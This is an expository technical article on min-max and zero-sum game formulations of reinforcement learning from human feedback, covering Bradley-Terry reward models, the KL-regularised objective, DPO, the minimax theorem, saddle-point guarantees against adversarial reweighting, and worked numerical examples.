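# Min-max game formulations of reinforcement learning from human feedback

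## Preference training, the KL penalty and zero-sum games

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In this standard form, training is a maximisation problem with a single decision-maker. A min-max formulation turns it into a game by adding a second player, the adversary, which chooses part of the standard that the language model has to meet so as to make the result as bad as possible. The language model has to do as well as it can against that choice. The adversary is added because the score may be wrong. Human comparisons are noisy and usually come from a small number of people, and a model that does well only if the score is exactly right may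 do badly when the score is slightly wrong.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer has to write a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for "a helpful answer", and learning systems tend to exploit loopholes in rules that are only roughly right. By comparing behaviours, people can supply the objective without writing it down.

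### From comparisons to a reward

A prompt $x$ is the text a user gives a language model, and a response $y$ is the text the model returns. The model generates the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, called the policy and written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

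Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date. The annotator preferred the second answer. The comparison enters the training data as the prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the other response $y_l$.

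*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the method to language models, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. For the InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses at a time, so that one ranking of nine yielded 36 pairs. Comparisons are still noisy, and these labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

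Turning such choices into a score requires an assumption about the noise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

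Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Since only differences matter, adding an amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. The assumption also rules out cyclic preferences, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

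The reward model is a learned estimate of $r$. In practice it is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the recorded comparisons, which is the same as choosing the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. A preference model takes two responses and returns the probability that the first wins. It is more general than a reward model because that probability need not come from a pair of scores.

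Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the unseen group's choices, against 72.4% for labellers whose data they had trained on. This accuracy is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other, so much of the remaining error probably reflects disagreement between people, which more data of the same kind would not remove.

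### The KL-regularised objective

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to solve

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, usually one that has already learned to imitate human-written answers. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

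$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The regularisation weight $\tau > 0$, which many papers write as $\beta$, controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference policy.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their experiments on writing style, the labellers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. These reasons don't determine the size of $\tau$. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles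 and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In other experiments they adjusted the weight during training to reach a target divergence, because runs with the same weight could end up at quite different distances from the reference.

The problem has an exact solution, and most of the game formulations rely on it. The derivation here follows Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Each prompt poses a separate problem, so it is enough to consider one. Writing the divergence as an average over the policy's own responses turns the objective into

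$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[ r(x,y) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big].$$

Dividing by $-\tau$ changes the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\tau} \Big].$$

Now define a candidate policy by reweighting the reference and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one:

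$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\Big).$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + r/\tau = \log \pi^* + \log Z$, and substituting this into the previous expression leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x).$$

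The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the unique optimum is $\pi^*$, which is proportional to the reference policy times $\exp(r/\tau)$. Multiplying back by $-\tau$ shows that the maximum of the objective for this prompt is $\tau \log Z(x)$.

Suppose there are two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy produces each half the time. The optimal policy gives the better response 73% of the time at $\tau = 1$, 88% of the time at $\tau = 0.5$, and almost always at $\tau = 0.1$. If the reference policy produces the better response only 1% of the time, $\tau = 1$ raises this to less than 3%, while $\tau = 0.1$ raises it above 99%. A response with probability zero under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward. Comparisons leave the reward undetermined up to a shift $f(x)$ that depends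 only on the prompt, but this shift multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the policy.

Computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible response, so developers approximate the optimum. They have traditionally used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and changes the policy in small steps. Ziegler and colleagues compared PPO's output with the exact solution for a small model and a known reward, estimating that solution by reweighting many samples from the reference policy. A significant gap remained after two million sampled continuations, though longer training mostly closed it.

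Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which solves the formula for the reward, $r = \tau \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau \log Z$, and inserts the result into the Bradley-Terry model, where the $\log Z$ terms of the two responses cancel. The developer can then fit the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma\big(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\big)$.

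All of this assumes that the comparisons are reliable, so training can go wrong even when the optimisation succeeds. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, and on news articles 98% of the sentences in its summaries came whole from the source. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't told them to penalise copying, and they suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate. The KL penalty limits how far a policy moves to increase such a reward, but it doesn't change the reward. Letting an opponent choose the reward, or the data used to learn it, requires some game theory.

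### Two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player chooses a strategy, and whatever one player gains the other loses. The outcome can therefore be described by a single number, the payoff, which one player tries to maximise and the other tries to minimise. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) opens with a game called Pick-a-Hand. Hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two coins in his right. Chooser picks a hand and keeps any coins in it.

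| Payoff to Chooser | Hider: one coin, left | Hider: two coins, right |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser picks left | 1 | 0 |
| Chooser picks right | 0 | 2 |

A pure strategy is a single definite action. Suppose Chooser has to announce hers before Hider moves. Hider then plays a best response, meaning a strategy that does as well as possible against the one he faces. He leaves the announced hand empty, so Chooser gets 0 whichever hand she names. This is the max-min of the game, the highest payoff the maximiser can guarantee when she commits first. If Hider has to commit first, Chooser takes whatever he has hidden, so he hides one coin and loses 1. This is the min-max, the lowest payoff the minimiser can hold his opponent to when he commits first. In any game, the max-min can never exceed the min-max, because moving second cannot hurt, and in this game it is lower by one coin.

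A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. Suppose Chooser announces that she will pick left with probability $p$ but keeps the actual draw secret. Her expected gain is $p$ if Hider uses his left hand and $2(1-p)$ if he uses his right, and Hider will use the hand that gives her less. Her best choice makes the two equal, at $p = 2/3$, and guarantees her an expected gain of 2/3 of a coin. If Hider announces first instead, and hides on the left with probability $q$, his expected loss is $q$ if Chooser picks left and $2(1-q)$ if she picks right. His best choice is also $q = 2/3$, which limits his expected loss to 2/3. The result is the same in both cases, so with mixed strategies the order of announcement does not matter, even though, as Kandasamy points out in *Two Player Zero Sum Games*, going second seems preferable.

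That common number is the value of the game. The two strategies form a saddle point, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium. A best response to the opponent's saddle-point strategy can still be exploited. When Hider plays $q = 2/3$, either hand gives Chooser an expected payoff of 2/3, so always picking left is also a best response. But Hider could then switch to his right hand, and she would get nothing.

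John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the max-min equals the min-max in every finite two-player zero-sum game once the players may mix. RLHF needs the result for more general sets of strategies. A sufficient version of the minimax theorem is this. Let $\Pi$ and $Q$ be convex, compact sets, and let the payoff $J(\pi, q)$ be continuous, concave in $\pi$ for every $q$, and convex in $q$ for every $\pi$. Then

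$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \min_{q \in Q} J(\pi, q) = \min_{q \in Q} \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi, q),$$

and a saddle point exists. A set is convex if every weighted average of two strategies in it is also in it. Compactness, in finitely many dimensions, means that the set is bounded and contains its own boundary. Concavity in $\pi$ means that averaging two of the maximiser's strategies gives at least the average of their payoffs; convexity in $q$ is the mirror image for the minimiser. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved equality under weaker conditions, with quasi-concavity and quasi-convexity in place of concavity and convexity, a weaker form of continuity, and only one of the two sets compact.

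The order of moves can matter when the payoff is not concave in the maximiser's variable and convex in the minimiser's. For example, suppose one player chooses $x$ between 0 and 1 to maximise $J(x,y) = (x-y)^2$, and the other chooses $y$ in the same range to minimise it. This payoff is convex in $y$, as required, but it is also convex in $x$. If the maximiser goes first, the minimiser sets $y = x$ and the payoff is 0. If the minimiser goes first, its best choice is $y = 1/2$, the maximiser then chooses $x = 0$ or $x = 1$, and the payoff is 1/4.

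On the policy's side, RLHF meets the conditions almost automatically. A policy is a mixed strategy whose actions are responses. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and the distributions over them form a convex, compact set. The expected reward is linear in these probabilities, and subtracting $\tau$ times the KL divergence makes the payoff strictly concave. For continuity, the reference policy should give every response some probability. The conditions on the adversary's side are harder to meet. For example, a collection of three reward models is not a convex set, but the set of all their weighted averages is. The argument applies to probabilities rather than neural network weights, because averaging the weights of two networks does not generally average their policies.

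### What the second player may control

The general form of the problem is $\max_\pi \min_{q} J(\pi, q)$, where the adversary picks $q$ from a set that the designer specifies. The adversary may have a KL penalty of its own, with weight $\tau'$, which holds it near some reference distribution. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, survey a range of alignment methods from this angle. For RLHF there are four main choices of what the adversary controls:

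- The reward. The adversary picks a reward function from an ambiguity set, for instance all those that fit the recorded comparisons about equally well, and the policy maximises its score under the least favourable one. Cai and colleagues also describe training a policy and a reward model against each other, because a fixed set of comparisons goes stale as the policy's responses change.
- The weighting of the data. The adversary moves weight towards the comparisons, or the groups of people, on which the policy does worst. Liu and colleagues mention versions of DPO that optimise against worst-case changes to the preference data. Cai and colleagues class methods that protect the worst-off group as non-game methods, although a minimum over groups has the same mathematical form as a move by an adversary.
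- The prompts. The adversary is an attacker, often itself a language model, that searches for prompts to which the policy responds badly. The policy then trains on what the attacker finds.
- The competing response. The adversary is a rival policy $\pi'$, and the payoff is the probability that a labeller prefers the policy's response to the rival's, minus $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and plus $\tau'\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so that each side pays for leaving the reference. This version needs only a preference model, and so it still makes sense when preferences are cyclic and no single reward could represent them.

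## What a saddle point of the regularised game guarantees

Adversaries that choose reward models, groups of labellers or rival responses all play the same kind of game. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The adversary picks a condition $z$ from a finite list, where a condition is whatever the designer has put under its control, and the policy's response $y$ then earns a payoff $u(y,z)$. Both players may mix. If the policy is $\pi$ and the adversary's distribution over conditions is $q$, the raw payoff is the average

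$$U(\pi,q) = \sum_{y,z} \pi(y)\, q(z)\, u(y,z).$$

The regularised game charges each player for leaving a reference distribution:

$$J(\pi,q) = U(\pi,q) \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;+\; \tau'\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0).$$

The policy maximises $J$ and the adversary minimises it, so a term that raises $J$ penalises the adversary. The adversary's reference $q_0$ is the designer's estimate of how common or plausible each condition is, such as each group's share of users. As $\tau'$ grows without limit, the adversary approaches $q_0$ and the problem becomes ordinary RLHF with an averaged reward. At $\tau' = 0$, the adversary can move to the worst condition without penalty.

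*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) studies the case in which the adversary is a rival policy with the same reference and weight as the policy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) gives each player its own reference and weight, and subtracts only that player's penalty from its utility. Adding the opponent's penalty to each player's utility makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's decisions, because neither player can affect the other's penalty. Outside language modelling, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses the same form, with a policy that drives a simulated car and an adversary that controls the surrounding traffic. The adversary's reference is a model of ordinary traffic, which keeps the adversary's manoeuvres plausible.

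### Why there is exactly one saddle point

The policy's penalty makes $J$ strictly concave in $\pi$ and the adversary's penalty makes it strictly convex in $q$, so a saddle point exists by the minimax theorem. *RSPO* (2025) uses the same theorem for a wider family of convex penalties.

To see that there is only one saddle point, suppose that $(\pi_1,q_1)$ and $(\pi_2,q_2)$ are both saddle points. Both have payoff $V$, the value of the game. Since $\pi_1$ is a best response to $q_1$, $J(\pi_2,q_1) \le V$. Since $q_2$ is a best response to $\pi_2$, $J(\pi_2,q_1) \ge V$. So $J(\pi_2,q_1) = V$, which makes $\pi_2$ a best response to $q_1$ as well. A strictly concave function has only one maximiser, so $\pi_2 = \pi_1$. The same argument with the players exchanged gives $q_2 = q_1$. If $\tau = 0$, the adversary's strategy is still unique but the policy's may not be.

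Each player's best response follows from the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective. Against a fixed $q$, the policy faces an ordinary RLHF problem whose reward for $y$ is the average of $u(y,z)$ under $q$. Against a fixed $\pi$, the adversary faces the same problem with the sign of the payoff reversed. At the saddle point both hold at once:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\sum_z q^*(z)\,u(y,z)\Big), \qquad q^*(z) \propto q_0(z)\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\tau'}\sum_y \pi^*(y)\,u(y,z)\Big).$$

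The policy moves towards responses that score well under the adversary's weights, and the adversary moves towards conditions in which the policy does badly. Each formula contains the other's solution, so finding the pair requires an iterative algorithm. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) derives the two formulas for the case where the adversary is a rival policy, and symmetry then reduces them to a single equation. With uniform references, the reference factors disappear, leaving the formulas in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022).

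Game theorists call this solution a quantal response equilibrium. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in 1995 to describe players who choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) explains that it is also the equilibrium of a game in which random noise from a Gumbel distribution disturbs the payoffs. The penalty can therefore represent imperfect knowledge of the payoffs as well as a wish to stay near a reference.

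### The guarantee

At the saddle point, no change of $q$ lowers the payoff, so $J(\pi^*,q) \ge V$ for every $q$. Writing out $J$ and moving the penalties to the other side gives

$$U(\pi^*,q) \;\ge\; V + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \tau'\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0) \qquad \text{for every } q.$$

This is a lower bound on the policy's raw payoff, excluding all penalties. The value $V$ already has the policy's penalty subtracted, so the second term adds it back. Only the last term depends on the adversary. The bound is highest when the conditions occur in the reference proportions, and it falls as their proportions move away from the reference.

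For a single condition $z$, the divergence is $\log(1/q_0(z))$. A condition with reference weight 10% lowers the floor by $2.3\,\tau'$, one with weight 1% lowers it by $4.6\,\tau'$, and one with weight 0.01% by $9.2\,\tau'$. A condition the designer left out has infinite divergence and gets no guarantee. So people in small groups, whom robust training is often supposed to protect, get the weakest guarantee unless the designer raises their reference weight or lowers $\tau'$.

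When the adversary is a rival policy $\pi'$ and the payoff is the probability of winning a comparison, symmetry fixes the value at 1/2. With equal weights and a shared reference, the guarantee becomes

$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi') \;\ge\; \tfrac12 + \tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

The policy loses at most half of its comparisons against any rival that stays at least as close to the reference as it does, but a rival that diverges further might win more than half. At $\tau = 0.1$, the inequality allows a rival whose divergence exceeds the policy's by 3 to win up to 80% of comparisons.

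The driving paper proves a looser result of the same kind. It shows that a car's expected return on real roads is at least its return against the trained adversary, minus a term proportional to the square root of the adversary's KL divergence from a model of ordinary traffic. The bound assumes that real traffic is close to that model. The subtracted term also contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on each time step relative to the one before, so when $\gamma$ is close to 1 the term can exceed any return the car could earn. The inequality for $U(\pi^*,q)$ avoids both problems because it compares payoffs in a single game with known conditions. But it covers only the payoffs that the designer wrote down, so if every reward model on the list overrates long answers, the guaranteed score does too.

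### The soft minimum

The floor has a closed form, which shows what the policy is really maximising. Fix a policy and write $f(z) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,u(y,z)$ for its expected payoff in condition $z$. The adversary minimises $\mathbb{E}_q[f] + \tau'\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|q_0)$, which is the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}_q[-f] - \tau'\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|q_0)$. This is the RLHF objective with reward $-f$, and its maximum is $\tau'$ times the logarithm of the normalising constant. Reversing the sign gives the soft minimum,

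$$S_{\tau'}(f) = -\tau' \log \sum_z q_0(z)\, e^{-f(z)/\tau'}.$$

Substituting in the adversary's best response reduces the game to a single maximisation over the policy $\pi$, with objective $S_{\tau'}(f) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Here the nonlinear average $S_{\tau'}(f)$ replaces the ordinary average.

Because $S_{\tau'}(f)$ is a minimum over all $q$, every policy, even an untrained one, satisfies $U(\pi,q) \ge S_{\tau'}(f) - \tau'\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|q_0)$. The saddle-point policy is special only because it maximises this lower bound after the policy's own KL penalty is subtracted.

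For large $\tau'$, each exponent is small, and expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

$$S_{\tau'}(f) \approx \mathbb{E}_{q_0}[f] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{q_0}[f]}{2\tau'}.$$

A heavily penalised adversary therefore acts like a small charge for doing better in some conditions than in others, and in the limit the average alone remains. For small $\tau'$, the condition with the lowest payoff dominates the sum. If $z_{\min}$ is that condition, keeping only its term gives an upper bound, and replacing every payoff by the lowest gives a lower bound:

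$$f(z_{\min}) \;\le\; S_{\tau'}(f) \;\le\; f(z_{\min}) + \tau' \log\frac{1}{q_0(z_{\min})}.$$

As $\tau'$ goes to zero, the two bounds meet at the true minimum over conditions with positive reference weight. The rarer the worst condition, the smaller $\tau'$ must be for the soft minimum to be close to the true minimum. The same expression with its sign reversed is the entropic risk measure in mathematical finance, a way of pricing a gamble that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

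### A worked example

Suppose there are two conditions, with reference weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy cannot tell which one it is in. For example, the conditions could be two groups of users who send identical prompts. Response $a$ suits the majority but fails the minority, while response $b$ is acceptable to both.

| Payoff | Condition 1 (weight 0.9) | Condition 2 (weight 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
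| Response $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| Response $b$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Set $\tau = 0$, so that the policy may move freely, and let it play $a$ with probability $p$. Its expected payoff is $0.6 + 0.4p$ in condition 1 and $0.6 - 0.6p$ in condition 2. The soft minimum is

$$0.6 - \tau' \log\big(0.9\,e^{-0.4p/\tau'} + 0.1\,e^{0.6p/\tau'}\big).$$

The policy maximises this by minimising the bracket. Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.36\,e^{-0.4p/\tau'} = 0.06\,e^{0.6p/\tau'}$, so $e^{p/\tau'} = 6$ and $p = \tau' \ln 6$, capped at 1.

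| Adversary's weight $\tau'$ | Probability of $a$ | Average payoff | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict max-min) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| 0.56 or more (average training) | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

The policy reaches the solution of average training at a finite weight, $\tau' = 1/\ln 6 \approx 0.56$. At any larger weight, such as $\tau' = 1$, the adversary has no effect on the policy, so training with it produces the same model as ordinary training.

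The adversary's weights at the saddle point stay at 0.6 on condition 1 and 0.4 on condition 2 as $\tau'$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5. This is because a policy with $\tau = 0$ mixes only if both responses have the same expected payoff, which happens only when condition 1 has weight 0.6. Changing $\tau'$ instead changes how often the policy has to play $a$ for the adversary to shift to those weights.

At $\tau' = 0.3$, the value of the game is about 0.693. We can then compare the guarantee with what the policy earns for different mixtures of conditions.

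| Weight on condition 2 | KL from reference | Guaranteed payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 0.662 | 0.815 |
| 0.1 (reference) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.761 |
| 0.4 (saddle point) | 0.311 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.540 | 0.546 |
| 1 | 2.303 | 0.003 | 0.277 |

The guarantee is exact at the adversary's chosen mixture and close to exact near it. If all users are in condition 2, the guaranteed payoff is close to zero, although they actually receive 0.28. A designer who cares about that group should compute its payoff directly rather than rely on the general inequality.

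The best $\tau'$ depends on how much average payoff the designer will give up, which the algebra cannot determine. The driving paper tested several weights and got the best results from a moderate one, 0.1. At 5.0, the adversary barely departed from ordinary traffic and rarely exposed a weakness. With a weight near zero, the adversary always picked the worst case, and the trained cars did worse, probably because the attacks overwhelmed them early in training. In these experiments, a small $\tau'$ seems to have made a good solution harder to learn, which is a separate problem from the lower average payoff at the exact solution shown in the table.

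### Penalties and hard constraints

A designer could instead set a fixed limit on how far each player can move. The adversary can then choose any $q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(q\|q_0) \le \delta$ without penalty. This is easier to interpret because the guarantee covers every mixture within the radius $\delta$ equally and does not cover the rest.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the penalised and constrained versions of the game between rival policies are equivalent. They needed the result because they analyse methods under hard limits on divergence, while developers train with penalties. Every solution of the penalised game also solves the constrained game whose radius equals that solution's divergence from the reference. Conversely, every solution of a constrained game solves the penalised game for some penalty weight.

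The argument from penalties to constraints takes one line, and it also works when the players differ. For any $q$ whose divergence is no larger than that of $q^*$, the saddle-point inequality gives

$$U(\pi^*,q) - U(\pi^*,q^*) \;\ge\; \tau'\big[\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|q_0) - \mathrm{KL}(q\|q_0)\big] \;\ge\; 0,$$

so the adversary cannot gain by switching to another mixture within the radius. The mirror image holds for the policy. For the converse, Gölz and colleagues treat the limit as a constraint in an optimisation problem. The theory of Lagrange multipliers then supplies a price per unit of divergence at which a player would choose to stop exactly at the limit, and that price is the penalty weight.

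Although the two formulations are equivalent, the weight and the radius are not interchangeable as controls. The radius that matches a given weight depends on the payoffs, so it can differ between prompts and cannot be known before solving the game.

In the worked example, the adversary's divergence at the saddle point is 0.311 for every $\tau'$ from 0.1 to 0.5, so all of those solutions match the same radius. The policy always plays $a$ if the radius is smaller, because the adversary cannot put as much as 0.4 on condition 2, and always plays $b$ if it is larger. At exactly 0.311, every mixture of $a$ and $b$ is optimal. Each penalised solution therefore solves the constrained game, as the proposition requires, but changing the radius makes the policy jump from one response to the other, while changing the penalty moves it gradually. A positive $\tau$ would smooth the jump.

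### Approximate saddle points

Training never reaches the saddle point exactly. The duality gap measures how far a pair $(\hat\pi,\hat q)$ falls short:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi,\hat q) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi,\hat q) - \min_{q} J(\hat\pi,q).$$

Adding and subtracting $J(\hat\pi,\hat q)$ splits the gap into what the policy would gain by switching to its best response plus what the adversary would gain by switching to its own. Neither gain can be negative, and both are zero only at a saddle point.

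Suppose that the gap is at most $\varepsilon$. The first term is at least $V$, because the policy can always secure the value of the game. So the second term is at least $V - \varepsilon$, and the guarantee survives with a deduction of $\varepsilon$:

$$U(\hat\pi,q) \;\ge\; V - \varepsilon + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \tau'\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|q_0) \qquad \text{for every } q.$$

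The penalties also turn the gap into a distance. A player's shortfall from its best response equals its penalty weight times its KL divergence from that response, an identity that Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, use in their convergence proof. Applied to the saddle-point strategies, it gives

$$\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*) + \tau'\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\|q^*) \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

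A trained policy with a gap of $\varepsilon$ has a divergence of at most $\varepsilon/\tau$ from the saddle-point policy. For a gap of 0.01, this bound is 0.1 at $\tau = 0.1$ but 10 at $\tau = 0.001$. In the second case, the policy may behave quite differently from the saddle-point policy even though its worst-case value is almost the same.

When the players are rival policies, a single policy can play both roles, and the gap then depends on that policy alone. Tiapkin and colleagues report half this gap, which is the amount by which the policy's worst regularised win rate falls below 1/2. Cai and colleagues describe a small gap as a formal certificate of approximate alignment. A small gap means that no opponent can exploit the policy much in the specified game, which amounts to alignment only as far as the preference model is right. The gap is also hard to compute for a language model because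 it requires the best response among all possible policies, whereas a developer can only train some opponent and see how well it does. If that opponent is weak, the gap looks smaller than it is.

A separate question is how the regularised saddle point performs if the penalties are removed and both players may move freely. *The Harder Path* (2026) states that its exploitability in the raw game is at most proportional to the penalty weight. Combining the two saddle-point inequalities shows where the constant comes from. The raw gap is at most

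$$\tau \max_y \log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \tau' \max_z \log\frac{1}{q_0(z)}.$$

This bound is useful for a game with a few actions. In the worked example it gives 0.69, and the true gap is 0.32. But it is vacuous for a language model at ordinary settings. If the reference model gives a 200-token response an average probability of one half per token, then $\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) \approx 139$. With $\tau = 0.03$ the first term exceeds 4, while a win probability can't exceed 1. The guarantee for a trained model therefore applies only to the regularised game, not to play against unrestricted opponents.

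### Conditions the policy can see

The worked example assumed that the policy could not observe its condition. If the prompt reveals the condition, the policy answers $a$ in condition 1 and $b$ in condition 2, for payoffs of 1 and 0.6. Its average payoff rises to 0.96 and its worst-case payoff is 0.6, both at least as high as those of any policy in the earlier table. There is no longer a trade-off between average and worst case, and the solution is the same for every $\tau'$.

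This holds in general because the soft minimum rises whenever the payoff in any one condition rises. If the policy can choose a separate distribution for each condition, it maximises each payoff separately, regardless of the weights on the conditions. The adversary can still reduce the payoff to 0.6 by moving all its weight to condition 2, but no policy does better there, so this changes the value of the game and not the solution.

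This matters for an adversary that reweights prompts, since the policy always conditions on the prompt. With a KL penalty on the policy, the result also depends on how the designer averages that penalty. If the adversary's weights apply to both reward and penalty, the solution for each prompt is the same as in ordinary RLHF. If the penalty keeps the original prompt distribution $\rho(x)$ while the reward uses the adversary's $q(x)$, the effective penalty weight on prompt $x$ becomes $\tau\rho(x)/q(x)$. If the adversary makes a prompt three times as common, for example, its penalty weight falls to $\tau/3$. This changes how far the policy moves on each prompt, but it still moves towards the same responses.

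Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, find the same division in a game between rival policies. They replace averages with risk measures, which put extra weight on bad outcomes, at four places in the training loss. Risk over prompts, or over the response pairs sampled for training, affects only the path of training and leaves the solution for each prompt unchanged. This is because the loss is a squared error that the ideal policy brings to zero on every prompt and every pair, so weighting some errors more heavily cannot move the minimum. Risk over groups of annotators or over the opponent's responses does change the solution, because it changes the target that the policy is trained to match.

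The separation is exact only if the policy can adjust its answer to each prompt independently. A neural network shares parameters across prompts, so giving more weight to hard prompts can change what it learns. Many real conditions are also partly visible. A prompt's dialect or topic may suggest who is asking without making it certain. The result is a smaller version of the hidden problem, in which the probabilities of the groups given that prompt replace 0.9 and 0.1.

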